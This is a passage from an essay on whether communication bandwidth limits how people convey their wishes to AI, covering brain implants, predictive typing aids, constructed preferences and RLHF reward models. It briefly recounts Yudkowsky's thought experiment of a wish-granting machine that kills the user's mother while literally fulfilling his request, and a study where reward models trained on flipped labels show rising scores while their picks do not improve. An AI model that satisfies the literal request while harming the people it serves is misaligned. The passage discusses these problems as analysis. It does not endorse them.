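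The cursor results offer some evidence for this. Musk told Fridman that only about 10 to 15 percent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working, yet Arbaugh's best score in 2024 was about 70 percent of P15's record. However, Live in the Future concludes that speed follows the number of electrodes almost directly, based on the two people in the touch-typing study. The one with 384 electrodes typed 110 characters a minute, and the one with 128 typed 47. But two people can differ in many other ways, and the slower one had ALS. Neither comparison varies the number of electrodes in the same person, so both are weak evidence.

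The slowdown from confirmation is easier to estimate. If a user reads every decoded sentence before releasing it, she can't communicate faster than her reading speed of 28 to 45 bits per second. Even with instant, perfect decoding, she would be about two to three times as fast as a narrator. To go faster, she would have to release sentences without reading them. People do this all the time when they talk, because the effort of speaking already shows that they mean the words. Decoders of attempted speech can rely on the same effort, but then they are limited by how fast the user can attempt to speak. A device that decoded private inner speech might escape that limit, but it would need some other way to distinguish a message from a passing thought.

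Jiang also argues from evolution. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, but their main rhythms have kept similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that the brain has to keep time with muscles, whose basic proteins have changed little. A stream of intentions running thousands of times faster than the body would therefore need timing that brains never evolved. This makes a thousandfold speed-up seem unlikely, but I/O rates depend on how much information each step carries as well as how often the steps occur. The eye sends large amounts of information in parallel under the same biological constraints. The argument would be stronger if it explained why intentions can't run in parallel.

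*Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, a Substack essay by mdserruya, makes a blunter objection. It argues that bonobos and humans have similar eyes, ears and hands, and so roughly the same input and output bandwidth, but humans differ in how their brains are organised, so "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo". The comparison is imperfect, since bonobos have much poorer voluntary control of their voices. It is still a good reply to the idea that extra channels would make people more intelligent, which Musk's talk of merging with AI sometimes suggests. The objection is weaker against his claim about alignment, because someone who already knows exactly what she wants doesn't need a better brain to convey it, and might well benefit from a better channel.

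### What present speeds may underestimate

Implants may also become faster than their records so far suggest. Nearly all the systems above copy something the body does, such as moving a mouse, writing with a pen or speaking, and their speeds may partly reflect the limits of those movements. Łysoń describes an alternative that Neuralink is already testing, in which the decoder is meant to identify the object the user is aiming for and move the cursor there at once. This could remove the time the cursor spends crossing the screen, although the user would still have to decide where to go.

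Prediction could save more time. At 2.3 keys a second, a user takes 26 seconds to spell out a 60-character reply. If an AI that has followed the conversation offers four complete replies and one is right, she can pick it with a single selection. Reading all four takes 5 to 9 seconds, so she saves about two thirds of the time or more. If none fits, she has lost those seconds and has to spell out her reply or settle for one that is close to what she meant.

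Most of this gain comes from a better prior. Choosing among four replies conveys 2 bits, and the AI supplies the rest. Jiang accepts that such methods can raise the effective rate of communication. But they also work with an ordinary keyboard, so they are a weak reason to get an implant.

The case for implants is much stronger when a person's body prevents them from communicating quickly. Live in the Future puts a cursor-based implant from 2017 at about 8 words a minute, and Harrell now manages seven times that. The paralysed person who needed 6 minutes to decide on a request, 40 to spell it and 3 to check the answer would take about 15 minutes instead of 49 if she could spell seven times faster. A user who can talk would lose time by switching, because today's fastest speech implants would take about twice as long as speaking to deliver the same request.

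## How many bits does it take to state a wish?

The better a listener's prior predicts what the speaker wants, the shorter the message can be. Suppose an employee wants an AI to fetch one of the million documents in her company's archive. If the AI treats them all as equally likely, she has to supply about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. At 10 bits per second, that takes 2 seconds.

Now suppose the AI knows that she has a budget meeting tomorrow, and already gives the right document a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then 10 bits are enough, and she needs only 1 second. But if the document belongs to a project she left years ago, the AI may put its chances at 1 in 10¹², and she will need 40 bits, or 4 seconds. All three figures follow from the same formula:

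bits needed = −log₂ *q*

Here *q* is the listener's prior probability for the intended meaning. Each time *q* halves, the message must be one bit longer. If the listener has ruled a meaning out completely, *q* is zero and no message can convey it, however long.

A 20-bit catalogue number could pick out any one of a million documents, but most wishes have no catalogue number. People describe what they want in ordinary language, which tends to have short expressions for common meanings and needs longer explanations for strange ones, so an unlikely document can take 40 bits. If the employee's description provides only 20 bits of evidence, it raises the odds of the unlikely document a millionfold, from 1 in 10¹² to about 1 in a million, and the AI will still conclude that she meant something else. The main danger of a bad prior is therefore that the listener may stop listening too early, rather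 than the extra 2 seconds.

Over many messages, the average cost is

average bits = H(*p*) + Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

where *p* stands for how often the speaker really means each thing. The first term is the entropy, and the second is the penalty for a wrong prior, which is never negative. The colleague who orders soup on half of all days costs a well-informed assistant 1.75 bits per lunch. An assistant who confuses her with a pasta lover, and expects pasta half the time, curry a quarter, and soup or salad an eighth each, needs 2.625 bits on average. An assistant with no idea at all needs only 2, so a wrong prior can be worse than none.

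### Shared background in place of speed

*Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) suggests that slow communication has shaped human intelligence. Lawrence divides a person's or machine's computing power by its communication bandwidth and calls the result its embodiment factor. A desktop computer in 2017 could do about 10 billion calculations and send about a billion bits per second, which gives a factor of 10. For a person, he takes about 10¹⁸ calculations and 100 bits per second, which gives 10¹⁶. The brain's computing power is a guess based on what it might take to simulate one, but even if it is a million times too high, the human factor would still be a billion times the computer's.

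Lawrence compares people to a racing car with a Formula 1 engine and bicycle tyres, because they can think much faster than they can communicate. In conversation, they use the spare thinking power to work out what the other person already knows, what she is likely to want, and which few words will matter most.

He illustrates this with a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A man whose partner's mother is seriously ill comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa. He goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she realises that he knows. Lawrence likens the gesture to a parity check, a single bit that helps a receiver confirm that a message has arrived intact. Boiling the kettle conveys very little information, and between strangers it would mean only that someone was making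 tea. It means so much here because the couple already share nearly everything else.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) describes building this shared background as a large initial effort that makes later messages easier to convey. Children spend years learning a language, and afterwards a sentence such as "Let's carry this box into the lounge" can replace a long list of instructions for individual muscles. How much background people should build depends on what they need to say. Scuba divers get by with a few hand signals that each have one exact meaning, while American Sign Language is as open-ended as speech and takes far longer to learn.

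Training a language model on human text is a similar investment, and it can make very short requests work. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person with a robotic exoskeleton that predicts what she is likely to want. She could get a drink by saying "Siri: sip beer", and the exoskeleton would work out the movements.

### Expanding a few letters into a sentence

Communication aids for people who can't speak are a good place to test this, because every keystroke takes their users so much effort. People who type by looking at letters on a screen usually manage fewer than 10 words a minute. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing* (Cai, Venugopalan et al., 2024) describes SpeakFaster, a system built to speed them up. The user types only the first letter of each word, such as "ishpitb", and a language model uses the conversation so far to suggest five possible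 sentences, one of which might be "I saw him play in the bedroom". If none is right, the user can spell out a word or replace a wrong one.

In simulations, SpeakFaster saved 66 percent of keystrokes, compared with 48 percent for a conventional predictive keyboard. The initials alone were enough for about two thirds of the turns in a conversation. Without the preceding conversation, that share fell by about half, even though the user typed the same letters. Two users with ALS entered text 29 to 60 percent faster with SpeakFaster than with their usual method.

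Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026), in *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, got a similar result with Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model. They gave it the first letter of each word in a sentence, along with a description of the scene, the speaker's emotion and the purpose of the remark. One of its five suggestions had the right meaning up to 88 percent of the time, about twice as often as without this context. But the initials came from artificial sentences rather than from people who use such aids, and another language model judged whether the meanings matched. Wrong suggestions can also be hard to recognise. The letters "h-w-t-g-o-a-p" fit both "he wanted to go out and play" and "how we think governs our actual perception".

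Suggestions save a smaller share of time than of keystrokes, because the user has to read them and choose one. In *MindChat*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) added GPT-4o to a system that lets people spell through electrodes on the scalp. This cut keystrokes by more than 62 percent, but spelling time by only a little over 32 percent. When 19 people without disabilities tried SpeakFaster on a phone, they pressed far fewer keys but wrote at about the same speed as before.

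Kimura (2026), in *3-Key-Input*, studied how few keys a person needs for typing by dividing the alphabet among two to five keys and using language models to infer the text. In one layout, "you", "him" and "oil" are all typed by pressing the same key three times, so only context distinguishes "call you" from "call him". Kimura puts the information content of English at roughly 1.1 bits per character. Two keys supply at most 1 bit per press, which is too little for error-free text even with a perfect model. Three keys supply up to 1.58 bits, which is enough in principle.

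GPT-4o got 23 percent of the characters wrong with two keys, 9.5 percent with three and 5.4 percent with five. (Kimura gives 9.5 percent both as the average for three keys and as the figure for business text alone. Conversational and technical text did worse, so the true average may be nearer 14 percent.) Three keys still produce errors because grouping letters this way is a crude code and the model predicts imperfectly. A stronger model, o1, cut the errors to 6.6 percent but took 80 seconds per sentence. The experiment had no human typists, so it shows how much a good prior can make up for having few keys, but not how pleasant such a keyboard would be to use.

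### The cost of being unusual

A language model fills gaps in a request with whatever is most likely, so its mistakes fall mostly on people who want something else. Suppose 95 percent of people who make a certain request mean one thing by it, and 5 percent mean another. Making the meaning clear takes 0.07 bits for the majority and 4.3 bits for the minority. If nobody adds anything and the AI always picks the common reading, it will be right 95 percent of the time but wrong for everyone in the minority.

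The same thing happened with Kimura's three keys. Technical sentences had about twice as many wrong characters as business ones, and the model tended to replace specialist terms with everyday words, such as "quantum" with "system". A random ten-letter password has no typical version, so it takes 47 bits however much English the listener has read. In *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) therefore want researchers to test communication aids on names, acronyms and passwords too. They also warn that correcting a system that guesses whole sentences can take the user more effort than the guesses save.

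A wrong guess may also change what people say. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 people from India and the United States wrote short texts, some with suggestions from GPT-4o. When they were asked about their favourite food and festival, GPT-4o often suggested pizza and Christmas. Both groups finished about a third faster with the suggestions, but the Indian writers gained less speed from each one they accepted. Their essays about the festival of Diwali also became more generic. One writer without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while another who used the suggestions wrote about family gatherings and gifts.

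The researchers then trained a program to tell which country a writer came from. For emails asking for leave, it was right 83 percent of the time when people wrote without AI and 60 percent when they wrote with it. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The AI-assisted texts were faster to write but contained less information about their writers. The drop in accuracy is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the emails came from a fairly small group of writers.

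One remedy is to give each person a model with a better prior about them. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how Weinberg, who types to communicate because of a speech impairment, trained a model on seven months of his own messages and used it for three months. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, but kept every word in 114 of those. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, though his speed varied so much that the difference may not mean much.

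The model didn't receive the rest of the conversation, which partly explains why he accepted so little of what it suggested. It also learned only some of his ways of talking, because he had removed swearing and dark humour from the training data. He didn't trust the model to use them at the right moment. Even good suggestions could change what he said. Once, while describing a study, he accepted an accurate ending to his sentence that he hadn't meant to write.

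### How long is a description of human values?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that even simple wishes depend on a great many things people value. In his main example, an imaginary machine can bring about any outcome its user specifies, and the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The user asks the machine to get her far away from the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the distance, which fulfils the wish.

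The user could add that she must be alive, but she might survive with terrible injuries. He could rule those out too, but the machine might save her by harming someone else. Each added condition leaves other bad outcomes open, because people care about many different things and no short rule generates them all. A safe wish would have to include almost everything that matters to the person making it.

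Yudkowsky also describes a kind of genie to whom one can safely say, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". That sentence has 43 characters, so by the typist's measure it takes a little over 4 seconds. Telling a firefighter "My mother is in there!" takes even less time. Neither message is more complete than the one that killed the mother, but the firefighter already knows that people want their mothers alive and well.

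In a note added later, Yudkowsky denied that he had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values. He wrote that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about the algorithmic complexity of those values, and so about how much information has to get into an AI's goals. Whether an AI that understands people's values will also act on them is a separate problem. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. It can be very large even when the message a particular listener needs is short. Dictating *Hamlet*, which has about 30,000 words, would take over four hours at 10 bits per second, but a listener who owns a copy needs only the title.

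In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured something similar for language models. They looked for the shortest program that makes a model good at a task when the program can use everything the model has already learned. Such a program might contain a few worked examples, compressed using the model's own predictions so that whatever the model already expects takes few bits. Without such a program, the models solved between 3 and 30 percent of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, which a person could send in a little over 7 minutes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72 percent.

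Following detailed instructions took more bits. The models needed slightly over 10 million, or nearly 12 days at 10 bits per second, to reach their best scores. But models that had already been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, gained little beyond 10,000 bits, or 17 minutes.

These results support the idea that a well-read listener needs to be told only what it doesn't already know. They don't show how long a description of someone's values would be, since the tasks were maths, translation and following instructions. The 4,358 bits also cover only the finished program, not the data and computing used to find it, and nobody could write that program by hand.

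An AI often lacks only a little of the information it needs to carry out an everyday wish. If one birthday dinner in 20 includes a guest who can't manage stairs, telling the AI about it takes 4.3 bits, or less than half a second. A thousand personal facts at 10 bits each would take 17 minutes. A daughter booking a table for her father has time for that, but she has to realise that the AI doesn't know he can't manage stairs.

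### When would an AI need a whole lifetime?

Bandwidth becomes the bottleneck if the AI needs everything a person has ever learned. Zheng and Meister estimate that someone who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire at most about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. A cable could transfer that much in seconds or minutes, but a person expressing it at 10 bits per second would need another 100 years.

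The limit may be too low, since Zheng and Meister's own rates for reading would make it roughly three to four times higher. People might also learn unconsciously at a much faster rate. Zheng and Meister doubt this, and point to kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The experience changed the wiring of their visual cortex, but Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens learned only about 2 bits, because the stripes narrowed the range of angles they saw from 180 degrees to about 40. This argument works well for simple statistics of what the eye sees, but is less convincing for things like recognising a friend's walk, where there is much more to learn. However, nobody learns at full speed day and night, which makes the true amount smaller.

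An AI would need nearly all of this only in unusual cases, such as reproducing a particular person, memories included. A machine that had never encountered anything human would also need much of it, because it would lack the background people share. Present language models got much of that background from terabytes of text. People typed that text slowly, but millions of them did it over many years, and no single user has to send it again.

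The case for bandwidth as the bottleneck is strongest when someone wants an AI to act for her in all her affairs and decide as she would. If general knowledge about people let the AI predict 99 percent of what she has learned, she would still have to talk for a year without a break to convey the rest. A channel a thousand times faster, such as Musk hopes for, would cut that to about 9 hours. If the AI could predict 99.99 percent, she would need less than 4 days even at today's speed. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth, or how much of the remainder would ever affect a decision.

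She also wouldn't have to say it all herself, because the AI could learn from her old messages and other records, as Weinberg's model did. That bypasses the slow channel but has drawbacks. Weinberg avoided swear words and certain jokes while the app was recording him, and the finished model sometimes suggested intimate details of his life in front of the wrong people.

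## Do people have settled preferences to convey?

The woman who wants a table for her father's birthday may be certain that he can't manage stairs but have no idea how much extra she would pay for a quiet room. If an AI asks her, she will probably name a figure anyway. Psychologists have found that people often work out such answers on the spot, and that the answers depend on how the question is asked. They call these constructed preferences. If her figure is one of them, a faster channel couldn't have conveyed it earlier, because she didn't have it until the AI asked.

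### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Some of the best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

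In one experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a risky one, and chose which they would rather play. In one pair, both bets were worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. If they had consulted the same stored value both times, they should have put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of them priced the risky bet higher every time they had chosen the safe one.

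Carelessness doesn't explain this well. The students chose the safe bet but priced the risky one higher in 42.5 percent of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1 percent. Random slips should have produced both reversals equally often if the students really favoured each kind of bet about half the time, as their choices suggest. They also rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later contradicted them. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions, and made every choice and set every price three times. Eleven of them still reversed at least some of their preferences.

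Lichtenstein and Slovic think people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. This explanation fits the results from 49 further pairs of bets, where the size of the prize affected prices but had almost no effect on choices. The size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices.

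One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen a safe bet over a risky one all three times he was asked, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the risky one. A trader could sell him the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would then be 150 points poorer and own no bet, and the trader could start again.

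### Wording and irrelevant numbers

The wording of a question can matter as much as the type of answer it calls for. In Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. In one group, 72 percent chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A second group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22 percent chose the certain one, under which 400 people would die. Sending a student's choice to an AI takes 1 bit, but that choice doesn't show how the same student would have answered the other version.

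Even an obviously irrelevant number can change how much people say they would pay for something. In an experiment described in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), 55 business students looked at six products and said whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy one. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They knew which of the two they preferred but had little idea how much either was worth to them.

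The same thing happened when people knew exactly what they were pricing. In a second experiment, they listened to an unpleasant tone and considered a hypothetical offer of either 10 or 50 cents to hear it again. They then set their own prices for listening to the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Both groups asked for more for longer tones, but those who had considered the 50-cent offer asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered the 10-cent offer asked for about 40. The gap didn't close over nine rounds.

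These effects may be smaller than the early experiments suggest. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined the results of 53 studies of starting numbers and prices, and notes that later studies found weaker and less consistent effects than earlier ones. In one large experiment, a random price did not detectably change what people would accept for a bottle of wine. The keyboard result is therefore better evidence that people's prices can be this unsettled than that they usually are.

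### Answers with no opinion behind them

In the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions about government policy every two years. Only about 13 in 20 people took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by coin toss. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many of them had no opinion and answered more or less at random. Such answers are now called non-attitudes.

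The timing of the changes supports Converse. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have differed more after four years than after two, but they didn't. A mixture of firm opinions and coin tosses would produce this pattern. If 30 percent of people never change their answer and the rest toss a coin each time, 65 percent of answers will match after either two or four years. Converse found that this model fit the answers almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. He estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the public had a real opinion on it.

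People who had shown an interest in a topic elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions. This is evidence against bad wording as the cause of the unstable answers, since the questions were clear enough for those who cared. An AI that asks its user fifty questions about the tone and layout of a report will probably collect some non-attitudes too, and it can't recognise them from a single round of answers.

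### Defending a choice one didn't make

People may not notice when somebody changes their answer. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had picked and asked for their reasons, but for three of the fifteen pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed the switch immediately in 13 percent of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26 percent counting those reported later. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Some explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

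Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on the kind of task that companies use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Fifty paid online participants each saw 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each. For ten of the pairs, they also had to explain their choice on a page that showed only one response. On four of those ten pages, it was the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to object to 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four.

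What they wrote is more revealing than the headline figure:

| What the explanation referred to | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
| The response the participant had really picked | 69 |
| The response on the page | 42 |
| Nothing specific, as in "Good response. I like it" | 71 |

In 42 trials, or 21 percent, people clearly defended the response they had rejected. One participant had picked an explanation of how Lucifer and the planet Venus both came to be called "morning star". The swapped response wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, yet the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". But in another 69 trials, the reasons people gave still fitted their original choice. They may have written from memory without rereading the page, so they seem to have kept their original preference. The 91 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many people had no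 preference.

The sample is large enough to show that most people in this setting miss most swaps. Wu's error range of 86 to 94 percent assumes the 200 trials are independent, but each person contributed four, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. It's harder to say what the result means for professional annotators, who usually just click on the better response, often with both still on the screen. Having to write an explanation might make people read more carefully, or it might make them write something whether or not it makes sense. An ordinary platform would also have stored the click before any swap, so missing the swap would not have put a wrong label into the data.

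A more worrying result for the labels themselves is that Wu's participants agreed with the existing judgments of the same responses only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Some of that disagreement may come from differences in taste, which people could hold quite firmly.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested what happens when the labels are wrong. In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's comparisons to give higher scores to the outputs it predicts they will judge better. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had published, flipped between 10 and 50 percent of the labels at random, and trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data.

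Flipping 16 percent of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. For the larger model, it took 33 percent. Accuracy, the usual test, hardly changed at first. The smaller model picked the preferred response 0.9 percentage points less often with 10 percent of labels flipped, and 4.5 points less often with 30 percent flipped. This makes sense because random errors rarely overturn a clear majority. If 80 of 100 people prefer one response and a fifth of all their labels are flipped at random, about 68 labels will still favour it.

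Errors were more harmful when the two responses had similar scores. When Wu flipped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the smaller model reversed its ranking on 40 percent of test pairs. When he flipped the 30 percent with the largest gaps, it reversed its ranking on only 23 percent. People's preferences are probably also least settled when the responses are close.

Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, as expected, because such labels contain no information about what people prefer. But the scores from the model trained on those labels kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

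The experiment shows that a developer could miss quite a lot of wrong or unsettled labels. It doesn't measure how common such labels are in real datasets, because Wu made all these errors on purpose.

### Can experience settle a preference?

The economist Charles Plott offered a different reading of such results in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He proposed the "discovered preference" hypothesis, that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. Someone who has never worked at a standing desk can't say what one is worth to her, but after using one for a month she probably can. In the abstract of *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott acknowledged that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, and wrote that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes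 as much.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews give him some support. The researchers pressed eleven students to resolve their contradictions. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they saw how a trader could exploit them. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. Still, a student could remove the contradiction by changing either the choice or the price, so becoming consistent doesn't prove that the student had discovered an existing preference.

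The experiments with unpleasant tones are harder for Plott to explain, because participants had already heard the tone, heard it again whenever their asking price was low enough, and received real money. Ariely and colleagues also ran auctions in which six to eight people competed to be paid for listening. Bids within each group converged, but groups that had started from a 10-cent offer stayed far apart from groups that had started from a dollar. Feedback from other people only helped each group agree on an arbitrary price. The sessions lasted about 25 minutes, though, so months of experience might do more.

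Other economists treat a wavering answer as a sign of a weak preference. In a random-utility model, every option has a value *u*, and chance influences make people sometimes choose the option they value less. In a common version, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*_A − *u*_B))

If A's value is higher than B's by 0.4, a person will choose A 60 percent of the time, and if it's higher by 3, she will choose it 95 percent of the time. Inconsistent choices are then evidence of what she prefers, because someone who picks A six times out of ten likes it slightly more. Reward models usually rely on the same formula. It works well when the options are close in value, but it assumes that the same values determine every answer, so it can't easily explain why students chose one bet and put a higher price on the other so much more often than the reverse.

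A faster output channel would save little time in measuring weak preferences between written responses, because reading takes most of the time. It takes about 200 choices to tell a 60 percent tendency from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. If each choice is between two 100-word responses, reading them all takes about 2 hours and 45 minutes at a typical 240 words a minute. Pressing a button 200 times takes about 3 minutes, which is the most a perfect output channel could save.

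The best reason to believe in stable preferences is that people are consistent, and agree with each other, when one option is clearly better. The students who couldn't put a price on a keyboard still knew that they preferred it to a trackball. People who had asked for very different sums to hear the tone ranked it about the same in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. Preferences about trade-offs are less settled, but the woman booking the restaurant already has a preference about the stairs, and if the AI doesn't know about them, telling it will help.

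### What a faster channel would carry

When a preference is unsettled, the answer depends on how the question is worded, even if a faster channel delivers it sooner. Noise is a different problem because repetition can correct it. The colleague with the unreliable lunch buttons could make up for errors by pressing more often, and a faster channel would let her do that in little extra time. But putting the disease question to thousands more students would only establish more precisely that about 72 percent choose the certain option when they read about lives saved. To discover the inconsistency, somebody has to ask about deaths as well.

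An implant that read people's minds before they answered might not find a better answer than the one they give. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, such as $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and settle on a figure only when they have to. At best, the implant would find that range, which would be more useful to an AI than a single figure influenced by an irrelevant number. But the person could also say "somewhere between five and thirty dollars" in about 3 seconds.

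### Finding out by reacting to drafts

A better argument for speed is that people often learn what they want by reacting to something concrete. If an AI could show drafts and get reactions very quickly, the exchange might help people form their preferences as well as convey them.

Tversky and Kahneman give an example of how much presentation can help. They asked 150 students to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When another 86 students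 saw the combined results, all of them chose the better pair. An AI could do this arithmetic for its users and show them the combined effect of their separate wishes before they commit.

But the first draft may also shape what the user wants. Ariely and colleagues had people price three different unpleasant sounds, each after a hypothetical offer. One group got offers of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other got the same offers in reverse. Although both groups had seen all three numbers by the third sound, the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents to hear it, and the group that started at 10 asked for 45. If drafts work in the same way, a user who sees a formal invitation first may spend the next five rounds making small changes to it. Wu also cites choice blindness experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face went on to prefer it in later choices, so users who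 let a draft pass may come to believe it was what they wanted. None of these experiments involved drafts from an AI, so they are only indirect evidence.

A faster channel would also save little time in each round of feedback on a draft. Reading a 200-word draft takes around 50 seconds, and deciding what is wrong with it might take another 10. Typing "warmer, and mention the parking" takes an average typist about 7 seconds, and saying it takes 2 or 3. An instant channel would shorten the round by about 10 percent for someone who types and 4 percent for someone who talks.

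The order of the drafts may matter more. An assistant could show the user several different invitations before she reacts to any of them, so that she doesn't judge the rest against the first. Her choice would still depend on which ones the assistant included. She would need a little over three minutes to read four invitations and a second to say "the third one".

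## How much can an AI learn from inconsistent answers?

AI companies train their models on people's choices, even though people would make many of those choices differently on another day. Models can still learn from them, because an answer that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong contains some information, and enough such answers together may show clearly what people want. Whether they do depends on why people contradict themselves and each other.

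### From choices to a reward model

RLHF starts with many comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected its own. Paid online workers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. About 20 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the data. The researchers let the workers rely on their own intuitions and didn't expect them to check facts. The workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

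A reward model then learns to give every response a score, *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A over B) = e^(*r*_A) / (e^(*r*_A) + e^(*r*_B))

This is the random-utility formula with scores in place of values. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that someone picks A is 73 percent. Each choice raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, and a more surprising choice changes them more. Here a vote for B changes the scores almost three times as much as a vote for A (0.73 against 0.27). The changes cancel out once the predictions match how often people choose each response.

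In the last stage, the language model writes new responses and the reward model scores them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical update rule, which makes the better-scoring response more likely but penalises the model for differing too much from its recent versions.

The scores don't record why people's votes conflict. If A gets three quarters of the votes, the gap between the scores settles at 1.1 whether everyone wavers and picks A three times out of four, or three quarters of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. In the second case, a model trained to produce A will disappoint the same quarter of its users every time.

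### Do people agree with themselves?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports the most direct recent test, though a very small one. Participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. Their choice stayed the same for 34 of 46 strong preferences and 17 of 29 slight ones.

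Slight preferences are probably less stable, but with ten people the difference could easily be chance. The 68 percent is uncertain by at least 10 percentage points either way. Participants could also rate two answers about the same, so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to no preference.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports an even smaller test, in which annotators rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale and later saw the same pairs in reverse order. They repeated their exact overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and their ratings moved by only a third of a point on average. Judging similarity may be easier than deciding which answer one prefers.

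People are also less consistent when the wording of the instructions changes. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, although they confirmed that the task was the same. (These are kappa scores, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.) A new test with ten annotators found a similar drop.

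### Do people agree with each other?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. Agreement was higher in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where the people who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and members of a separate group agreed 77.3 percent of the time.

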